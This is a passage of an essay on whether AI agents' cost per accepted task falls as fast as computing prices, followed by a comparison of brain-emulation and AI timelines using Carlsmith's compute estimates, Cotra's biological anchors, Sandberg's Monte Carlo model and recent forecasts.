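Even the price per token is an average of several prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of coding agents, programs that let a language model read files, edit them and run tests until it has finished a job. At the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and with the agent set to think briefly, 90% of the tokens were text that the model had already processed. These tokens were billed at a discount and made up 27% of the bill. The tokens that the model wrote were under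 4% of the total but made up more than half of the bill.

Counting operations can also give a misleading picture of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. The two figures suggest that the price per operation is only a rough guide to the cost of running even the same program, though they measure quantities rather than prices.

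### What one accepted result costs

An employer cares about the cost per useful task, meaning everything it spends to get one result it can accept:

cost per useful task = (operations per attempt × price per operation) ÷ success rate + checking cost

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failures. If an agent succeeds half the time, the employer pays for an average of two attempts per success. This assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which favors the agent, since one that misunderstands a job may do so every time. The checking cost covers all the human time spent per accepted result, including time spent rejecting bad ones.

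Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time. Each attempt takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and 10¹⁸ operations cost $1, so the computing costs $2. An engineer who earns $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, which costs $20. An accepted result takes two attempts on average, so it costs $4 in computing and $40 in checking. If the price of computing halves, the total falls only from $44 to $42.

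| Situation | Computing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4 | $40 | $44 |
| Computing at half price, same agent | $2 | $40 | $42 |
| Half price, new agent that uses 20 times the operations and succeeds 80% of the time | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| Half price, new agent that uses the original number of operations and succeeds 90% of the time | $1.11 | $22.22 | $23.33 |

Halving the price of computing cuts the cost of the task by less than 5%, and even free computing would cut it by only 9%. In the third row, computing is cheaper and the agent is better, yet the task costs more than it did at the start. An employer would save money in that case by keeping the old agent, if the seller still offered it. The last row gives by far the largest saving, nearly all of it from the agent's reliability.

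These numbers are invented, and checking is sometimes very cheap. If a program has good automatic tests, for instance, the engineer may only need to glance at the result. But the success rate can matter this much in practice. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* describes a programming task that an agent solved 47% of the time when it thought briefly and 99% of the time when it thought for longer. The longer setting therefore costs less per solved task if each attempt costs less than 2.1 times as much, even before counting the cost of checking. The short setting did badly only when the agent received the original description of the bug. Across ten better-structured descriptions of the same task, the solve rate was 99.6%. The total cost should also include the time someone spends writing those descriptions.

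Long tasks make the success rate matter more. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and that it completes half of all five-hour tasks. It will then complete a quarter of ten-hour tasks and one in 256 forty-hour tasks. With *L* for the length of the task in hours, the expected computing cost of a success is:

cost per hour of work × *L* × 2^(*L*/5)

Halving the price of computing adds less than five hours to the length of task an employer can afford on a fixed budget. Making the agent more reliable helps much more, because it changes the exponent. The formula overstates the cost of agents that save their progress, that notice mistakes and go back, or whose failed attempts a person can finish. But it shows why cheaper computing alone wouldn't make week-long jobs affordable.

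This formula gives quite a different result for an emulation of a competent person. The emulation would succeed about as often as the person does, and its employer would check its work about as much as a colleague's. Its cost per useful task would therefore fall about as fast as the cost of computing and memory, until checking made up most of it. For language models, which already exist, it is harder to say whether useful work gets cheaper as fast as computing.

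### Posted prices hardly move

The most careful study of token prices is *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and used 4,605 test scores to place the models on a single scale of capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token from the same model fell by about 7% a year. Companies mostly leave the price of an existing model alone and release a better one at a similar price. To capture that improvement, Zhu used a hedonic regression, a method that economists also use for computers, in which the price of a product depends partly on its quality:

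log *p* = α + βθ + δ*t*

Here *p* is the posted price, θ is the model's capability, and β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The term δ*t* has a separate value for each month *t*, and its changes track the price of a given capability over time. Adjusted for capability in this way, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose by about 7% a year, so the whole decline comes from improvements in the models on sale.

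The result depends a good deal on how Zhu measures capability. Six of the ten tests that connect older models to newer ones showed signs that some models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving these tests out hardly changed the models' ranking, but it changed the estimated gaps in capability between them, which the regression depends on. Zhu's estimates of the annual fall range from 29% to 59%, depending on which tests are used and how the regression treats errors in the scores. A 29% annual fall is no faster than the long-run fall in the price of chips.

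Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, because cheap and capable models entered the market then. The index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. An eighteen-month record this uneven is a poor basis for predicting the next ten years.

### The same score for less money

A buyer who only wants a particular score can switch to whichever model reaches it most cheaply. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model to reach given scores on six benchmarks, or standard tests, over three years. The price per token of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the performance levels it studied, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were also the most recent, so it is less clear that they will last.

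These figures exaggerate the saving if the newer model writes more tokens to get the same score, as reasoning models usually do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by pricing the whole test, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time. It uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimates how the cost of a given score changed over time, keeping only models that offered a higher score or a lower price than every earlier one.

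| Test | How many times cheaper each year | 90% interval | Price observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The row for real software is the closest to paid work but has the weakest evidence. An interval that starts below 1 means the data are compatible with a rise in cost.

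The group also estimated how much of the saving came from cheaper chips. They took a fall of 30% a year in hardware costs from Epoch AI, which makes computing about 1.4 times cheaper each year. To separate better methods from shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that sellers can't add much of a markup. On the science questions the yearly factors are:

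1.43 (chips) × 3.2 (better algorithms) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for about a fifth of the fall. Their share is even smaller for the mathematics problems, where chips and algorithms contribute about the same as before but competition contributes a factor of 2.5. The split is rough, because open and closed models differ in more than their markups. On this evidence, though, a forecaster who looked only at hardware prices would have missed most of the fall in the cost of reaching a given test score.

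A larger estimate came in September 2026. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a report for Epoch AI that found the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, and puts the fall in cost at 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 a question, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*. That is a 750-fold fall, or over 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

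Roodman and Bye also say that the price fell six times faster than that of computing. They are comparing growth rates. On a logarithmic scale, a 13-fold yearly fall is about six times as fast as the 55% yearly improvement that Nordhaus found for computing in the twentieth century. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing series stops in 2001, and that the AI series has data only from 2023, with earlier years extrapolated. Chips have improved more slowly since 2001, so comparing the same recent years would widen the gap.

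The decline also slows with time. Yeniçağ reports that the price of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Over a full year, those rates would make the score about 75 times cheaper and about 5 times cheaper, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues see a related pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the highest scores got 31 times cheaper a year and the lowest only 1.7 times. Much of the saving seems to come soon after a model first reaches a score, when the only way to reach it is still very wasteful.

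On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, the measured fall in cost depends heavily on the starting price. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 a task for OpenAI's o3 at its most expensive setting in December 2024. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% in early 2026 for $0.52 a task, which is nearly 6,000 times less after little over a year. But o3 scored 88% at the $3,000 setting and 76% at one that cost roughly $20 a task. Measured from $20, the cost fell about 40-fold while the score rose from 76% to 98%.

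The 13-fold fall and Zhu's 40% measure different things. Roodman and Bye's figure applies to a buyer who always finds the cheapest model and setting that reach a given score, and it includes any saving from using fewer tokens. Zhu's is for the price per token across the whole market. Few companies change models every month to save money, so what most of them pay probably falls at a rate between the two.

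Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, which would be closer to what an employer needs. The results don't agree even on the direction:

| Months covered | Change in cost per task, per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | up 36% | down 46% to up 326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | up 120% | down 15% to up 475% |
| March to July 2026 | down 38% | down 77% to up 86% |

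The token counts behind these series come from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. For this reason, Zhu withdrew a finding about completed tasks that appeared in an earlier version. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest option in Epoch AI's data, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

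### Why the best models cost more to run

Record scores became more expensive even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model of the day on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if computing for a model becomes ten times cheaper, but gaining one more percentage point takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

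Only five to seven models set a record on each test during the period, so it would be unwise to extrapolate the 18-fold yearly rise very far. A separate calculation still supports the general point. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the test constant, and models below a fixed price had stopped improving much. But on the mathematics and software tests, cheap models improved nearly as fast as expensive ones. A mathematics score that cost $1 to achieve cost about 10 cents three months later.

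METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, distinguishes the two results by how they are measured. An evaluator can leave spending unlimited and report a model's best score, or fix a score and report the least spending needed to reach it. The second number exists only for models that can reach the score. Studies of falling prices report spending at a fixed score. Announcements of new records usually report the score at high spending, so a reader can't tell from them whether the new model is better value than the old one.

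### Ord's hourly rate

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons have grown exponentially for years. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked what had happened to the cost, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He notes that over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold. If every part of a model worked on every token, each task would take 400 million times as many operations. Chips became perhaps ten times cheaper per operation in the same period. The true increase is much smaller, because newer models often use only a fraction of their parts for each token and researchers have found other large savings. Still, it would be surprising if the cost hadn't risen.

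Ord divides the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate. If tasks get three times longer each year and cost three times more, the hourly rate stays the same and machines remain as competitive with people as before. If the cost rises faster than the length, machines become less competitive.

METR's total spending can't answer the question, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving and sometimes spends far more than it needs to. Ord therefore used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows how the horizon *H* of each model grows with the money *C* spent on a task. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly rate *C*/*H* lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found two points:

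- The sweet spot, where the hourly rate is lowest. Here the slope of the curve is 1, so 10% more money buys tasks 10% longer.
- The saturation point, where the slope has dropped to 0.1 and 10% more money buys tasks only 1% longer.

The return on an extra dollar begins to fall before the sweet spot, which is the point where it has fallen to the average return. Ord is therefore not quite right to say that diminishing returns set in exactly at the sweet spot, but the slip doesn't affect the costs he reads off the chart.

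| Agent | Where on its curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Tasks of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Any length | $120 |

With GPT-5, a 45-minute task cost about $10 and a two-hour task about $240, so the cost rose about 25-fold for a task less than three times as long. The agents also fail half of these tasks. If failures cost as much as successes, an hour's worth of successful work cost about $240 from GPT-5 on two-hour tasks and about $700 from o3 at its limit, not counting the cost of checking it.

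Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates at the sweet spot, and this relationship was stronger near the limit. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that real use of agents will lag further and further behind METR's trend.

He also acknowledges weaknesses in the analysis. The chart has few models. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates at that stage and may be several times too high, which matters because those models are the expensive ones. Some curves jump at the end because some models don't give their answers until the last moment. Most importantly, he plotted cost against the length of the horizon and not against the models' release dates, so the correlation between long horizons and high hourly rates doesn't show that the rate rose over time. The newest model on the chart is from August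 2025, and prices have changed a great deal since then.

### Longer jobs or worse value?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees with Ord's conclusion. It argues that agents spend more partly because they do larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, and that this isn't a sign of worse value. It instead compares the agent's cost with what a person would charge for the same job. If a new model does tasks twice as long for twice the money, the agent's cost as a share of the person's stays the same, and such improvements could continue without making the agent uneconomic. They become a problem only if each one raises that share, because employers will prefer the person once it goes much above 100%.

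Ord's hourly rate divides cost by the length of the task, so longer tasks don't look like worse value merely because they cost more in total. The stronger objection is that he compares models near their limits, where any model is poor value because, by definition, more money hardly helps. His comparison therefore shows how wasteful it is to push each model as far as it will go. An employer would want to know how long a task the agent can do at a price that is clearly worth paying.

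An evaluator can address that by capping spending, for example by counting a task as solved only if the agent spends at most 1/32 of what a person would cost. At Ord's figure of $120 an hour for human labor, the cap is $3.75 for each hour of human work. The table shows two invented agents.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task within the cap | 1 hour, for $3.75 | 4 hours, for $15 |
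| Longest task at any price | 2 hours, for $120 | 8 hours, for $1,920 |
| Hourly rate for that longest task | $60 | $240 |

Comparing the same two agents, Ord would see the hourly rate at the limit rise fourfold, to twice the human wage, and Redwood's side would see the length of cheap tasks grow fourfold. Both would be right. The cap matters to an employer with many four-hour tasks, while the limit matters to someone who wants to know when a machine will first manage an eight-hour task at any price. That person should expect a wait before such a task becomes affordable.

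Ord's own chart gives the reply some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 each cost 40 cents an hour at the task length where their hourly rate is lowest, well under a $3.75 cap, although Grok 4 came out about a year later and can do considerably longer tasks. OpenAI's o3 would exceed the cap at every task length, unless METR's price estimate for it was more than ten times too high. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can do longer tasks without having a higher hourly rate.

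The reply also has a weakness, because it works best if cost rises in proportion to the size of the job. That is most plausible for the kind of tasks in benchmarks, which have clear instructions and an obvious test of success. A senior engineer with a vague four-hour assignment spends much of the time working out what the assignment is. An agent that doesn't know the company may explore many wrong approaches first, so its cost could rise faster than the length of the job.

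An expensive ability may also become affordable soon after it first appears. In a related argument, Ord claims that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer and more expensive outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly once models reach it, and that there are few data on how this kind of training scales. GPT-5's two-hour tasks cost about $240 per successful hour, which would have to fall 20-fold to reach $12, a tenth of the engineer's wage. At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found for benchmarks, this would take 1.3 to 1.9 years. Those rates come from exam questions and a handful of software results, so they may not hold for long jobs. But even if the true rate were much slower, the delay would be far shorter than the decade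 or more that an emulation would need to reach cost parity.

### How much of the output is useful?

All of these studies count a task as done when it passes a test, but an employer may want more than that. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work from writing code to publishing software, and found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. At the 180% figure, each release involved about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. Measuring the cost of code would therefore have shown a much larger saving than measuring the cost of a finished release.

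The most likely explanation for the gap is that writing code was only one of several steps, and people still had to decide what to build, review the code and put it together. Making one step nearly free can't cut the total cost by more than that step's share. Part of the gap may also arise because each release contains more improvements, developers use the tools for experiments they never meant to publish, or software takes a while to find users.

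OpenAI has reported something similar from its own research. In September 2026 it announced that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This figure doesn't measure the time people lost on failed tasks, since it covers only successful ones.

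How much this matters depends on how much human time each intervention takes. Suppose a researcher paid $120 an hour would need six hours to do a task by hand, at a cost of $720. If the researcher spends five minutes helping an agent do it, the help costs $10. If the researcher has to spend an hour reading the agent's work to find out what went wrong, the help costs $120. If nobody can predict when the agent will need help, someone may have to watch it the whole time, which would use up most of the saving. Estimating the saving therefore requires knowing the total human time, not just the number of interventions.

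In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including the two that scored highest on its index of capabilities. None met the standard it sets for an employee. The models' work may still have been useful, and a single research institute has unusual needs. But the results show that a model can lead on tests and still fall short of what an employer would accept from a person. AI work at that standard doesn't yet have a price, just as METR can't give a cost for a score that a model never reaches.

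There is good evidence that the cost of passing a given test has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. The cost of a finished, accepted piece of work has probably also fallen for short, easily checked jobs, but more slowly, because people's time makes up a growing share of it. For long jobs with vague instructions, it's hard to say whether the cost is rising or falling.

### The price series that nobody has

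Better data would settle most of this. To collect it, someone would have to price a fixed set of real tasks every few months, using the agents available at the time and counting everything spent on getting an acceptable result.

The tasks should come from work that somebody once paid for, and should range from minutes to weeks. Zhu mentions two existing benchmarks designed around economically valuable work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but had scores on them for only eleven and twelve models. For each task, the evaluators would need to record:

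- what a competent person charges for it, including the checking that a person's work gets
- every attempt by the agent, with the tokens it used and the price actually paid for them
- the minutes people spent writing instructions, answering questions, checking results and repairing them
- whether the client, without knowing who did the work, accepted it

The evaluators have to count tokens anew each time, because stale counts ruined Zhu's estimates for completed tasks. They should report results under several spending caps as well as the best result at any price, which would let Ord and his critics answer their questions from the same data. They would also have to keep the tasks secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training will look far cheaper than it is.

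A fixed set of tasks becomes outdated because the work people pay for changes once machines can do the old work cheaply. Statisticians who track consumer prices handle the same problem by replacing a few goods at a time and pricing the old and new ones together for a while. The same method could work for tasks. Having people check thousands of results by hand would be expensive, but it would cost very little compared with what companies already spend on AI. A year or two of such data would show whether the cost per useful task follows the price of reaching a given test score, the price of a chip, or the wage of the person who checks the work.

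## What does emulation tell us about when superintelligence will arrive?

Human-level machine intelligence will arrive when the first method of building it succeeds. If *T*emulation is the date of the first working human emulation, and *T*other is the date when some other method succeeds, then:

*T* = min(*T*emulation, *T*other)

Emulation can therefore make superintelligence arrive sooner but not later. Slow progress in emulating worm and fly brains is no reason to expect slow progress in other kinds of AI. Emulation matters to a forecast only if it might come first, or if we can learn something from brains about what the other methods need.

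### From possibility to a deadline

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described emulation as one of several paths to superintelligence, along with AI that doesn't copy a brain, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks of people and machines. He argued that several paths make eventual success more likely, because an obstacle on one needn't block the others. He thought emulation needs less theoretical insight than AI but more technology. So much of that technology was missing that he ruled out emulation for about the next fifteen years. He thought AI would plausibly reach superintelligence first.

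Whole-brain emulation is a good argument that human-level machine intelligence is possible. It works best against people who accept that a computer could do what a brain does but doubt that anyone will ever work out how, because emulation wouldn't require a theory of how the brain produces intelligence.

A latest date is much harder to defend. Anyone who says that superintelligence will exist by 2060 at the latest, because engineers could copy a brain by then, needs all five premises of the brute-force argument to hold by 2060. If each has an 80% chance of holding by that year, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is:

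0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If the five premises are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 33%. At 95% each, the chance is 77%, and a forecaster who wants to be 95% sure of the deadline has to be about 99% sure of every premise. The premises aren't really independent, however. At 80% each, the chance could be as high as 80% if they tend to hold or fail together, or as low as zero if each fails in a different set of possible futures. The worm's wiring map is forty years old and nobody has yet built a good emulation from it, so 99% confidence in premise 2 by any particular year seems unjustified.

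### Four ways to estimate what a brain does

Forecasters also use the brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match a person, whether or not it emulates a brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) compares four ways of making this estimate.

| Method | Starting point | Result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The operations needed to model the brain's signals and learning well enough to do its tasks | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
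| Functional | A program that does the job of one part of the brain, scaled up to the whole | Varies with the part chosen |
| Limit | The brain's energy use and the physical minimum for erasing information | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | How much information the brain's parts send each other | Too uncertain to carry much weight |

The mechanistic range comes mostly from synapses. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each event gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

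The limit method relies on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the upper limit on the brain's useful operations per second.

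Moravec's estimate, which scales up from the retina, is a functional one. In the version of his report on Open Philanthropy's website, Carlsmith gave such estimates less weight because he was unsure how much computing it would take to fully reproduce the functions of the chosen part of the brain, and whether the retina resembles the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. The software condition is important because the estimate covers only running a finished program, not finding or training one.

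### How biological anchors produced a date

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to fill that gap in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She wanted to know when someone could afford to train a transformative AI model, roughly one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the brain estimates to guess how much computing such a model would need to run, then considered six ways to estimate how much it would need for training.

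| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Her weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
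| Evolution | The computing that all animals' nervous systems have ever done | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that every anchor was too low. The two simplest anchors show how wide the range is. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds (about 32 years), before any adjustment for how efficiently people learn. For evolution, she estimated about 10²⁵ operations a second across all animals for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ in total. That count runs from the earliest animals with neurons to modern humans, according to *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, which examines the objections to the figure.

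To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached a ceiling. Until then, these trends together multiply the effective size of the largest run by about 2.5 each year. This gave a spread of dates centred on the 2050s.

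The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defended the method as a way to set rough limits in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He argued that we can learn almost nothing about what engineers will need from the resources evolution used, because engineers work completely differently.

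By 2026 even people who admired Cotra's report thought the 2050s were too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that larger training runs would produce much more capable models, but no longer finds her central date plausible. It says the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A reply, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, argues that the computing requirement was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it badly wrong.

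At least part of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms, which has nothing to do with brains. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computing needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months, over three times as fast as Cotra expected. If the best model needs a million times more effective computing than is available, better algorithms alone would close the gap in about 50 years with a halving time of two and a half years, but in about 13 years with a halving time of eight months. The arrival date therefore depends at least as much on the rate of algorithmic progress as on anything neuroscientists could measure.

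### After the thresholds

Engineers have already passed the best-known compute thresholds. The H100, released in 2022, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, twice Carlsmith's central figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, which is twenty times the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Machines that did most human work did not appear immediately after either event.

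That shows that a threshold of this kind is a poor guide to when superintelligence will arrive, though it doesn't refute Carlsmith, who never claimed that having the hardware would be enough to produce the software. Once ordinary chips exceed the threshold, anything still missing must be something other than the raw speed of one machine, and forecasters can't use the brain estimate to predict how long the missing part will take.

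Many current forecasts therefore start from what AI systems do. The *AI 2027* scenario is an example. According to *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, praised Cotra's framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computing required. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

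In spring 2026, METR estimated that one model could complete tasks that take people 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching tasks of that length would take seven more doublings, or 28 to 31 months at the estimated pace. This calculation doesn't use any figure for the brain, but it has its own weaknesses. The agent only has to succeed half the time, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the test tasks are tidier than most jobs.

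Forecasters also watch how much AI research is done by AI systems, because automated researchers could speed up all the other trends. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company made this estimate itself, with help from its own models, so it is better evidence that the share rose quickly than of the exact share.

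### Sandberg's hundred thousand futures

Emulation might still get there first if other kinds of AI stall. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when it could arrive by drawing random values for everything he was unsure of and repeating the exercise 100,000 times. Each run contained:

- a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology, which determined the computing needed
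- a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with an equal chance for each tenfold step
- a future path for the price of computing, fitted to past data and eventually flattening out
- a year in the next thirty when serious work on scanning whole brains would begin
- a scanning delay after that start, typically about ten years, and a much more variable delay for the neuroscience

The emulation arrived when the last of the three requirements did:

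*T*emulation = max(*T*hardware, *T*scanning, *T*neuroscience)

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of data on the history of computing, Koh and Magee's in the main version and Nordhaus's in an appendix.

| Result | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of successful runs finish by | 2053 | 2047 |
| Half finish by | 2064 | 2059 |
| Three quarters finish by | 2080 | 2074 |
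| Runs in which hardware never gets good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |

The usually quoted median of 2064 from Sandberg's model leaves out the runs that fail. If we count them, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40%. With Nordhaus's data, the chance is about 25% by 2059 and never reaches 50%. These figures also assume that the neuroscience has a solution, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate the probability that it doesn't. His model is therefore strong evidence against using emulation to set a latest date for superintelligence.

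He admits that most of the inputs are his own guesses, and two now look optimistic. He assumed that machines would have enough storage many years before they had enough speed, but for the most efficient detailed models, memory turned out to be a tighter limit than speed. He also gave serious scanning work an equal chance of starting in any year from 2014 to 2044, which makes the average start 2029. No project to scan a whole human brain had begun by 2026, and removing the years already past moves the average to 2035.

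### Emulation dates beside AI dates

Schons's 2026 essay for Asimov Press gives more recent dates. It also estimates the cost of the whole project, whereas Sandberg's model budgets only for the computer. Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of such a project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If that project succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

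He calls these numbers optimistic and gives them very wide error bars. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and emulating a mouse could take another ten years and a human another 20 to 50. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from data on many brains and without any one person's memories. Such an emulation might need to be taught a profession before it could work in one.

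AI forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of the field in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such AI before 2100.

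| Forecast | What arrives | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that builds its successor unaided | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | General AI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 (median) |
| Schons, optimistic | Human emulation | Late 2040s |
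| Sandberg | Human emulation, if it ever comes | 2064 (median) |
| Schons, with 20 to 50 years added | Human emulation | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

Emulation has no realistic chance of arriving before general AI on the fast forecasts, and a small chance on the slow ones. If Sandberg's main results and the expert forecast are both right, there is a 20% chance of an emulation by 2053 and a chance of just under 60% that general AI doesn't exist by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 12%. The real figure is probably lower, because they aren't independent. Expensive chips would delay both technologies, and without capable AI, there would also be no software of the kind Schons expects to trace neurons almost without human help.

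### The case that emulation comes second

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, argues that emulation will come too late and cost too much to affect the arrival of superintelligence. The memo draws heavily on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, and its author used the language model Claude for many of the calculations. The memo forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. It then considers how long an emulation would take if such AI already existed and could do all the analysis and planning.

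| Step | Months | What keeps it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and compare behaviour | 2–4 | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Prepare and scan a human brain | 2–4 | The chemical treatment alone takes weeks |

The steps have to happen mostly in order, because the rules must be found before they can be tested in a mouse, and the mouse emulation should work before anyone destroys a human brain. The ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo rounds the lower end to about six months, assuming everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but describes more than a year as realistic. A cautious team might also want to test monkeys before humans.

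A superintelligent system might find a faster way to emulate a brain, but the memo argues that this is unlikely, because any method has to extract petabytes of information from structures about 15 nm across, and no known way of scanning a living brain comes near that resolution. Arguments about what a superintelligence couldn't invent are never very reliable. But the order of arrival doesn't depend on this one, since an emulation built with the help of human-level AI would arrive after that AI.

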